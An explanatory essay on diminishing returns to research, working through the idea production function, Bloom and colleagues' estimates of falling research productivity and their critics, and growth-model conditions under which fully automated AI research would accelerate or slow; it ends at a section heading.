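# Diminishing returns to research, and whether automating research can offset them

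## What is research productivity, and how can progress continue while it falls?

Research in many fields shows diminishing returns, meaning each further percent of progress takes more work than the one before. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up this growth, roughly 35% a year, for nearly half a century from 1971. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the research effort this took by dividing the total research spending of some forty chip and equipment makers by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By 2014 that number was 18 times its 1971 level.

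A steady trend in a technology can depend on a steeply rising research effort, and it may not continue once that effort stops rising. The supply of human researchers is limited. Machines that do research might lift that limit, and AI systems already do some of the work of developing better AI systems. Whether such machines could offset or more than offset the diminishing returns depends on a few quantities that economists defined long before there were such machines to study.

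Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that produced it. Turned round, the definition becomes an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, so that each accounts for 0.02 percentage points of growth. Suppose also that research productivity falls by 5% a year while the number of researchers grows by 5% a year. After 14 years there are about 200 researchers, each accounts for about 0.01 points, and growth is still about 2%. After 28 years, sustaining that growth takes about 400 researchers. For Moore's Law, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Research effort grew at about the same rate, which offset the decline.

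Output here means percentage growth, so research productivity can fall even while each researcher adds more in absolute terms. A chip engineer in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than an engineer in 1971 did, but raised the total by a smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

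### The idea production function

The identity holds whatever happens, so it cannot explain why research productivity falls. For that, growth economists use an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the technology level, the measure of how good the technology is. For chips it can be the transistor count. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is effective research labour: the amount of research work that people or machines do, counted in units of human researchers. Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one about growth rates:

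growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress at a given moment responds to more research labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists have not agreed on a value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark, partly because they count researchers by what it costs to hire them, so less talented recruits on lower pay already count for less. They also expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run, because a field that doubles its staff within a year will waste more of the new effort than one that doubles over a decade. Some economists have considered values above 1, because researchers in a larger network could learn more from one another.

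The exponent β (beta) measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as the technology level, A, rises. When A doubles, the growth rate from the same research labour falls by a factor of 2^β. It drops by 13% if β = 0.2, by half if β = 1, and to an eighth of its previous level if β = 3. The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the chip study, points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that β can be positive even where past discoveries make researchers more effective. If β is between 0 and 1, a higher A raises the absolute amount that a researcher adds, but not by enough to keep the percentage constant. If β is above 1, the absolute amount also falls.

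Research productivity can fall quickly each year even when β is low. If λ is 1, β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips, Bloom and colleagues get 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the US economy, they get about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3. Diminishing returns are therefore much milder in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster in chips. The yearly fall was steep because the industry hired researchers so quickly and chips improved so fast.

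### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

The equation has its present form because of a dispute in the 1990s. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which growth comes from people who look for new ideas. Its central insight is that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine or a field. A million people can use the same spreadsheet program, for example. Economists still accept this, but the model also made a stronger assumption, equivalent to setting β to 0 and λ to 1. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a constant number sustains constant growth for ever, and doubling the number permanently doubles the growth rate.

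This made the model attractive to people interested in policy. Abdih and Joutz (2006) explain that in Romer's model, a subsidy that moves more people into research raises long-run growth, and that this prediction depends on very strong spillovers from existing knowledge to new knowledge. The proportionality is an assumption, though, and nothing else in the model requires β to be exactly 0.

Jones (1995) challenged this prediction in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, using data from industrialised countries. If Romer was right, growth should have risen along with the research workforce. A companion article, also Jones (1995), reports that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development grew exponentially, while growth rates showed no such trend. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years.

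Jones kept Romer's account of ideas and let β be greater than 0, which gives the semi-endogenous growth model. Growth is endogenous because it comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on the growth of the population that supplies the researchers, which is set outside the model.

In the late 1990s, several economists tried to defend the assumption of constant research productivity by applying it to single products. They argued that a growing economy makes more kinds of products and its researchers spread across them, so the number working on each product may stay flat while the national total rises. National totals cannot refute this argument, so Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in individual technologies such as chips and crop seeds.

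### The steady state

The derivation below shows how fast a technology improves in the long run if β is above 0. In it, g_A is the growth rate of A and g_E is the growth rate of E.

1. The idea production function gives g_A = E^λ / A^β.
2. For g_A to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate: λ · g_E = β · g_A.
3. Therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_E = r · g_E.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort, which is the long-run percentage growth in technology for each percent of growth in research labour. If λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly the values for the US economy, and research labour grows by 4.5% a year, then r is one third and technology improves by 1.5% a year. In a steady state, research productivity always falls as fast as research labour grows, whatever the value of β, so here it falls by 4.5% a year.

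The formula no longer depends on the number of researchers, only on how fast that number grows. If a country doubles its research workforce once and then lets it grow at the old pace, its technology improves faster for a while and ends up better than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate gradually returns to where it was. Jones calculates that growth of 2% a year takes 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, but about 200 years if β is 0.2. A technology with a higher long-run growth rate gets there sooner. So when β is small and growth is slow, Romer's and Jones's models can look similar for generations.

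Later models in this tradition keep the link to population. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) add capital, research spending and the obsolescence of old knowledge, but long-run growth still depends on population growth and on exponents like λ and β. Saving and research budgets affect only the level, not the long-run growth rate. The researchers also find that progress may alternate between fast and slow periods if existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, but they present the parameter values behind their most complex swings as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates.

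### When the number of researchers stops growing

For decades the research workforce in rich countries grew faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research. That share cannot rise forever, and it will level off far below 100%. Education has a similar limit. Twenty years of education make a researcher more productive than ten, but the next generation cannot keep adding years at the same rate.

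Jones estimates how much of past growth came from such one-time gains. US income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes 0.7 percentage points of this to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to education, 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, and 0.2 to a higher employment rate. He attributes the remaining 0.3 to population growth, the only one of these sources that can continue indefinitely. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes an overall return of one third to research labour instead of estimating it, and a different return would change the split. Official statistics also probably miss a good deal of research. The individual figures are therefore less certain than the conclusion that most of the growth came from sources that have a limit.

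Growth in the number of researchers has already slowed somewhat. Jones reports that US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If those changes are permanent, the steady-state formula implies that long-run growth will fall by the same proportion, about a third. China's expansion makes up for most of the slowdown. With China and Russia included, the OECD rate fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%. But it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years advanced the frontier and how much caught up with it.

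The idea production function also shows what would happen if the workforce stopped growing or shrank. The table follows four paths for a century, all starting from growth of 1.5% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Research labour from now on | Growth of technology after 100 years | Technology level after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.5% a year | 1.5% a year | 4.5 |
| Grows 2.1% a year | 0.7% a year | 2.5 |
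| Stays constant | 0.3% a year | 1.8 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 1.6 |

With a constant workforce, the technology level keeps rising without limit, but its growth rate halves in the first 22 years and continues to fall. If the workforce shrinks, the technology level approaches a fixed limit, in this example about 1.8 times today's level. Jones shows that such a limit exists even under Romer's assumption of β = 0, although it is higher. He takes the possibility seriously because fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already too low to prevent their populations from declining in the long run.

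The number of human researchers can still grow substantially. By his count, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. If the spread of education in China, India and elsewhere multiplied the number of researchers by three to seven, and half of the effect arrived within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher over that century. That gain would be large but, again, one-time, because the workforce would stop growing once it reached its new size.

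Machines have long done part of the work of research. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers do tasks that people once did by hand or could not do at all. US growth did not speed up as these machines spread, although nobody knows how much it would have slowed without them. A machine that could do a researcher's whole job would count towards E directly. In the long run, the number of human researchers can grow no faster than the population, but the number of machine researchers can grow as fast as people are willing to build and run them. If machchine researchers raised the growth of E from 4.5% to 9% a year, the formula with r at one third would give steady growth of 3% a year instead of 1.5%. Research productivity would fall twice as fast as before, but progress would continue because the number of researchers would be growing fast enough to make up for it.

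That calculation treats the growth of E as set from outside, which is roughly true when the researchers are people. In AI research, the machines that do the work are also a product of the research, so the growth of E depends partly on the growth of A, and the steady-state formula alone is no longer enough to determine how fast either will grow.

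## How good is the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find?

How far machine researchers could speed up their own improvement depends heavily on β, the rate at which proportional progress gets harder as a technology improves. The best-known estimates of β come from a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. They cover computer chips, four crops, several fields of medicine, more than 1,700 companies and the US economy. In nearly every case, research effort grew much faster than the pace of improvement. Critics mostly question what this proves. They ask whether the result depends on the choice of units, whether single technologies can represent progress in general, and whether the problem lies with ideas or with how markets use them.

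### Measuring effort and output

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by a wage, the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer, so adjusting spending only for inflation would have made research seem to grow even when the number of researchers stayed the same.

A short derivation shows why wages are the right divisor. Suppose Romer was right in the sense that a given amount of research spending, R, always raises the technology level by the same absolute amount, so that dA/dt = αR, where α is a constant. Dividing by A, and both multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives:

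growth rate of A = (αw/A) × (R/w)

In the long run wages grow in line with technology, so the first bracket stays constant. The second, R/w, is the number of researchers the money could hire. If a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, growth divided by R/w should show no trend. Bloom and colleagues test for such a trend.

This method partly corrects for any fall in average ability as the workforce grows, because weaker recruits usually earn less. Without that correction, the results would be less relevant to machine researchers, because copies of one program do not get less able as their number grows. The correction is incomplete if the average ability of graduates fell as more people went to college, because graduate pay would then have risen too slowly and dividing by it would exaggerate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations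 with national income per person in place of graduate pay and found similar results. For manufacturers, they also counted scientists directly and found that research productivity fell by 6.0% a year, compared with 7.8% on the spending measure.

Research output has no common unit. Studies measure it by growth in the number of transistors on a chip, in crop yield per acre, or, for the whole economy, in total factor productivity. The measures for medicine and individual companies are cruder.

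### The results, case by case

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort across the US economy using national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mainly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower economic growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than 2. At this rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. The decline was interrupted in the 1990s, when growth recovered enough for research productivity to rise slightly.

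For chips, the size of the decline depends on whose research counts. Companies such as IBM, Samsung and Toshiba make many things besides processors. If Bloom and colleagues count each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, research productivity falls 8-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of 18-fold. With a broader count of research, it falls 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold decline, but that mainly reflects the growth of a company that did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. For all these figures, Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year, and any slowdown would make the decline steeper. In the published version, they also measure progress by the growth of total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry instead of transistor counts, and research productivity then falls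 between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011.

Bloom and colleagues compare crop yields with two measures of research effort. One covers only work on better seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic engineering, and the other adds crop protection, such as pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, effort on corn seed rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold. With crop protection included, effort rose about 5-fold and research productivity fell 12-fold. Soybeans and wheat show smaller declines on both measures. Cotton is the exception. With crop protection included, effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity grew by 1.3% a year. Yields could understate progress if farmers moved onto poorer land, but Bloom and colleagues reply that the total area under some crops shrank and that land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the results.

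The pattern is less regular in medicine. Spending figures by disease are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the number of scientific publications, and output by the years of life that people gain when fewer die of a disease. They find that from 1975 to 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of only 1.2 if every publication counts, but by 4.8 if only clinical trials do. For breast cancer the factors are 8.2 and 22.6. Both series rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped. For each publication on a cancer trial, the gain per 100,000 people fell from more than eight years of life in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Some fields may therefore get easier before they get harder. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the small decline for all cancers when every publication counts becomes a slight rise.

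For companies listed on US stock markets, Bloom and colleagues measure output by average growth over a decade in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. At the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms and stayed roughly constant at only 4%. Company growth is a poor measure of technical progress, because sales can change for many reasons besides research. The main sample also leaves out firms in decades when their sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues include those firms and limit the influence of extreme values, the decline is 6-fold to 8-fold, which still contradicts constant research productivity.

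### The yearly decline and β

The yearly fall in research productivity depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last and on how many improvements a field makes in a year. β measures only the first. The table gives the estimates from the 2017 version of the paper, with the growth rates implied by the declines and β.

| Case | Change in research productivity, % a year | Growth of the output measure, % a year | β |
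|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 35 | 0.2 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Corn, seed research | −9.9 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research | −7.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Wheat, seed research | −6.1 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
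| Cotton, seed research | −3.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Companies, by sales | −11.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Companies, by market value | −9.2 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Companies, by employment | −14.5 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Companies, by sales per worker | −4.5 | 4 | 1.1 |

The crop figures cover 1969 to 2009, and the company figures cover three decades between 1980 and 2015. Medicine is missing because its output is not measured as a growth rate.

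Research productivity fell at fairly similar annual rates for corn seed (9.9%) and chips (6.8%), but the declines differ greatly when measured per doubling of the technology. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times, a drop of about 13% per doubling. The productivity of corn-seed research fell 52-fold while yields rose by only about three quarters. At a β of 7.2, a full doubling of yields would reduce corn research productivity by more than 99%.

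Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip makers kept hiring researchers despite the decline in research productivity because better chips are useful throughout the economy and demand for them grew fast.

The past yearly rate of decline in research productivity would be a poor guide to how fast it would fall with machine researchers. If they produced ten years' worth of improvements in one year, research productivity would fall that year by as much as it otherwise would in ten. β would still apply, because it relates the decline to the amount of improvement rather than to time.

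The estimates of β assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, β for the US economy drops from 3.4 to about 2.7. The long-run return to research effort, r, hardly changes, because λ and β fall together. It is about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy.

These estimates also depend on the unit in which A is measured. Suppose that a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count. Usefulness then grows half as fast as the count, at 17.5% a year. Research productivity still falls by 6.8% a year, so β is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and r is halved. β can therefore be low for transistor counts but higher for what people want the chips to do.

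### Does the result depend on the definition of an idea?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises a technology by a fixed percentage. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Should-Read* (2017), agreed that research gets harder by this definition but asked why it should be the benchmark. He also found it unsurprising that innovations do less for human well-being now that people are so much richer.

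Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the same chip data can imply falling or rising research productivity, depending on what each idea is assumed to add. Productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because the yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

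Both calculations are correct, and they describe the same history. Forecasts from the idea production function do not depend on the choice between them, since the function allows for both when β is between 0 and 1. But the choice does affect what people can conclude about ideas in the ordinary sense. In an article for managers, Bloom and his co-authors wrote that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". Guzey and colleagues object, with good reason, that data on percentage growth cannot support that claim.

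Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition of research output changes from case to case. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count the years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy has risen along a roughly straight line. Crop yields also rose along roughly straight lines, but the paper measures their growth in percentages. If researchers choose the unit to fit the past trend, measured output stays flat by construction, and any growth in the number of researchers must show up as falling research productivity. Guzey and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to ask whether the historical pace is getting harder to maintain, but they deny that the answers for different fields add up to a general finding about ideas.

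The choice of unit makes little difference to the results for corn. Yields rose by only about three quarters over the period, so counting bushels instead of percentages would reduce the 52-fold fall in research productivity to about 30-fold. For medicine, the choice can change even the direction of the result. Guzey and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 when measured by percentage growth in life expectancy. But they consider it more realistic to assume that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the one before, because the risk of death climbs so steeply with age. Under that assumption, they find that research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. The medical results are therefore weak evidence for a general decline.

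### Can new fields make up for old ones?

Every existing technology can have diminishing returns without slowing overall progress, as long as people keep inventing new ones. Guzey and colleagues observe that a study of computing a century ago might have followed mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and nobody then could have known that transistors would replace them. Bloom himself said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new areas appear to offset this.

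The figures for the whole economy are meant to answer that question, because they include growth from entirely new products, and they also show a steep decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one gap in this evidence. If all the additional researchers went into improving existing products while a constant number looked for new kinds, research on new kinds could still be as productive as ever. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people searching for new products stays constant while the population grows.

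National figures have problems too. Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. It rises, for example, when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even if nobody has invented anything. The US figures for research effort also leave out research done in other countries.

Bloom and colleagues respond to such doubts by asking how large a measurement error would have to be to overturn their result. Research effort in their cases typically grows by 5% to 7% a year, so it doubles every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate would have doubled just as often. In the US economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, true growth of 1% a year then would imply growth of 23% a year now. A constant error, such as missing one percentage point of growth every year, could not explain why measured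 growth shows no such acceleration. Inputs missing from the data, such as knowledge from other fields, could overturn the result only if they had grown much more slowly than the measured ones.

This is a strong reply to the claim that bad data created the decline. But it leaves open whether research has become less fruitful or the economy has become worse at using its results.

### Harder to find, or harder to use?

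Teresa Fort and colleagues argue for the second possibility in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They link US firms to their patents, which measure invention more directly than sales or national output. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the average firm's patents per dollar of research spending have risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies too much for Fort and colleagues to be confident that it rose, but it did not fall, although the results of Bloom and colleagues might suggest that it would have.

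Firms might be patenting more trivial inventions than before. To check this, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. The telephone, the typewriter and frozen food all score in the top 5% on this measure. Firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. However, judging by its effect on its owner's share price, the average patent is worth less than in the past.

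The Asterisk essay takes this as a sign that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. It also cites a study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that the average US firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute a related loss of economic dynamism almost entirely to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. The reasons are unclear. Large firms may use their market power to keep competitors out, regulation may make entry harder, or investors may have become worse at finding promising firms.

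The patent results conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. If patents per dollar stayed level or rose while research spending grew many times over, the yearly number of patents must also have grown many times over. The US growth rate did not, so the average patent now adds a smaller percentage to output. This decline appears as a positive β in the idea production function, whatever its cause. Patent counts cannot show how much of the decline comes from the inventions and how much from the market, because a patent is a legal unit with no fixed technical size.

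Markets are unlikely to explain the whole decline. If the US economy still grew as fast as it did in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, instead of 41-fold. Markets could explain that remaining fall only if well-functioning ones would have turned 23 times the research effort into 23 times the growth. The market explanation also fits crop yields better than computer chips. Yields can stagnate because farmers do not buy better seeds, as Asterisk points out, but the number of transistors on the best available chip depends much less on how many customers a firm wins.

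*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) challenges the company-level results more directly. They use US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's accumulated research raises its revenue. They find that the return on an additional dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s, whether they assume that research loses 10% or 30% of its value each year. They also ask why managers did not notice and spend less on research if its productivity at firms really fell by 8% to 10% a year. Real spending on research grew considerably instead.

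An example shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose a firm with $100 million in sales and 100 researchers grows by 10% in a year, so that each researcher accounts for $100,000 of new sales. Years later the firm has $1 billion in sales and 1,000 researchers, and again grows by 10%. Each researcher still accounts for $100,000 of new sales, and the managers have no reason to cut the research budget. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has fallen tenfold, because the same growth rate now takes ten times as many researchers.

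Rivalry between firms could also keep private returns high while national growth stays low. Ando and colleagues conclude that research has become better at raising productivity but that its results become obsolete sooner, because competitors replace one another's products more quickly. They mention VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979 that lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better one in 1983. When one firm's gain is partly another's loss, a firm's return on its research is a poor measure of how fast the whole industry advances.

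### Which part of the finding survives

Despite these objections, the claim that steady percentage growth has required rising research effort still holds for chips however the research is counted, for three of the four crops on both measures, and for the US economy by a margin too wide for measurement error to explain. Romer's assumption that β = 0 fails in all of these cases. None of the critics shows that a constant number of researchers has sustained constant percentage growth in any of them.

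The exact size of β is much less certain. Each estimate comes from dividing one long-run average by another, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. For transistor counts, the 8-fold and 26-fold declines imply values of β between about 0.14 and 0.22, so the estimate is at least consistently low. For crops, adding crop protection to the research total lowers β by about 40% or more. The company estimates depend on sales and share prices and probably provide little evidence about any particular technology.

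The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established firms may do more research merely to protect their market position, or that too little basic research may have made other research less productive. An estimate of β from past data includes these effects as well as any real increase in the difficulty of discovery, and some of them might not apply to machine researchers.

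The cases also differ too much for one of them to stand in for AI. For transistor counts, r is about 5, so each additional 1% of research effort eventually improves the technology by about 5%. For corn seed, r is about 0.14, so the same increase improves it by only about 0.14%. Once the technology itself supplies the research effort, this difference can determine whether progress speeds up or fades.

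## When would fully automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Automated research can outrun diminishing returns more easily in a field that gets its machine researchers from outside than in AI research, which can supply its own. If a seed company rents AI systems to help it breed better corn, its supply of researchers keeps growing however badly the corn research goes. In AI research, each expansion of the automated workforce would depend on the AI systems making enough progress.

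### Steady growth with researchers from outside

The steady-state formula implies that constant progress requires research labour to grow at a rate of g_A / r. For the US economy, that is 1.5% divided by one third, or 4.5% a year. Machines can supply this growth if they can do all of the work. If the number of human researchers stayed constant, total research labour would have to reach about nine times today's level after 50 years, with machines doing about eight times as much research as the human researchers.

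When r is lower, research labour has to grow faster, but no value of r makes steady growth impossible. Corn yields rose by 1.4% a year, and r for corn-seed research is about 0.14, so research labour has to grow by 10% a year to keep yields rising at that pace. A company with a fixed budget could afford this if the price of machine research fell by about 9% a year.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that for much of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more technology, and growth accelerated over thousands of years. In the late 19th century, families in the richest countries became smaller as incomes rose, so higher output no longer led to more people. Growth in those countries then settled into a balance between rising numbers of researchers and diminishing returns. AI systems that do research could restore a similar feedback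 loop, because better technology would again lead to more researchers.

### When AI supplies its own researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which this feedback would speed up progress. It assumes full automation, meaning machines can do every task in AI research, and a fixed stock of hardware, so all progress comes from better software. A now stands for the quality of that software.

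The simplest measure of quality is inference efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to run a trained AI system. If an improvement halves the computing power that each automated researcher uses, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to A, and the rest follows from the idea production function:

1. With fixed hardware, E = kA, where k is a constant.
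2. Putting this into dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ gives dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate: c · A^(λ−β).
4. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1.

The steady-state formula gives the same result. If AI software improves by g a year, the automated workforce also grows by g a year, while constant progress requires it to grow by g/r. When r is 1, the workforce grows exactly as fast as required. When r is 2, it grows twice as fast as required and progress speeds up. When r is one half, it grows only half as fast as required and progress slows down.

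Software can also improve when developers learn to train a more capable system with the same computing power. Chan and colleagues get the same condition for these gains in training efficiency, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains. They call this assumption potentially questionable. A system that took twice as much computing power to train might do more or less than twice as much research.

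The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model of efficiency does not describe growing intelligence at all. It describes a "labour explosion", in which ever more copies of equally able researchers run on the same hardware. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also put research effort into making their successors smarter. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, so his figures are not comparable with λ/β, although both exceed 1 in the same cases.)

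### Three values of β

The table below shows how progress would unfold at three values of β if λ is 1 and the first doubling of the technology level takes a year. In each case, ten doublings multiply the technology level, and with it the automated workforce, by 1,024.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 71% | 100% | 200% |
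| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 32 times the initial rate | unchanged | 1/1,024 of the initial rate |
| Research productivity after ten doublings | down 32-fold | down 1,024-fold | down about a million-fold |

Research productivity falls in all three columns. At β = 0.5 it falls 32-fold, but the workforce grows 1,024-fold, so growth is 32 times faster than at the start. At β = 2 the workforce grows by the same amount, but research productivity falls a million-fold, so growth is about 1,000 times slower. We therefore can't tell from a decline in research productivity alone whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

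The yearly rate of decline in research productivity can even be misleading, because the steepest declines would eventually accompany the fastest acceleration in growth. In the first year, research productivity falls by 75% when β is 2 and by only 29% when β is 0.5. But growth then slows in the first case and speeds up in the second. After ten doublings, research productivity is hardly falling at β = 2, because there is hardly any progress, while at β = 0.5 it is falling rapidly.

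Technology can keep improving even as its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. At β = 2, for example, the technology level rises by the same absolute amount every year, so it eventually passes any given level.

Automation could also produce a large burst of progress when r is below 1, because the research workforce might jump in size when machines first become able to do the whole job. Suppose that β is 2 and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. Growth becomes ten times faster, then slows, returning to its old rate only once the technology is ten times better. The actual jump might be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. Their estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing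 power to run than today's systems. It also doesn't account for how well so many researchers could divide up the work, and λ could be far below 1 for such a sudden increase.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how much it speeds up with each doubling. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If both are half as large, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the last.

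Small changes in r around 1 matter less in the short run than in the long run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts of explosive economic growth as a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions about returns. In the software model, progress accelerates if β is 0.9 and slows if β is 1.1, but ten doublings take about 7.5 years in the first case and about 14 in the second. Either way, the technology improves a thousandfold within about 14 years. The two paths diverge dramatically only if the same β holds for many more doublings.

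### Why the model reaches infinity

If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, and so on. However many of these terms one adds, the total never exceeds 3.41 years. According to the equation, the technology passes every finite level before that date. The same happens whenever r is above 1, and the time until the infinite point is:

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) · g₀)

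Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the word has become a popular name for runaway progress in AI.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. Chan and colleagues argue that it could not happen because researchers, however many there are, must solve some problems in sequence, and because hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested the underlying equation only on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, so it may fail long before growth becomes extreme.

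Ord adds another reason, which is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If each round takes at least a month, no more than twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still accelerate if every round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but it cannot become infinite by any date. To become infinite, it would need the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

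He considers it more plausible that the generation time will reach some minimum. If each round then improved the system by the same percentage, growth would rise from its human pace to a much faster machine pace and stay there until the technology approached its limits. Such an explosion could transform AI within a few years without coming near a singularity.

Those limits also mean that r must eventually drop below 1. Chan and colleagues reach this conclusion because there is a maximum amount of useful work that software can get out of a given chip, although nobody knows how much progress is possible before r drops that low. Ord notes that an explosion might stall well short of the physical limits, for instance because neural networks are not the best possible design or because training data lacks some kinds of knowledge. An idea production function with a constant β leaves all this out,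 because it has no upper limit at any value of β.

Suppose r falls partway through because β is 0.5 for the first five doublings and 2 afterwards. The first five doublings take 2.8 years, and by the end of them growth is almost six times its initial rate. The next three take about two years, and by the end of them growth is below its initial rate. After these roughly five years, the technology is 256 times better, compared with about 18 times better if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

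### Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

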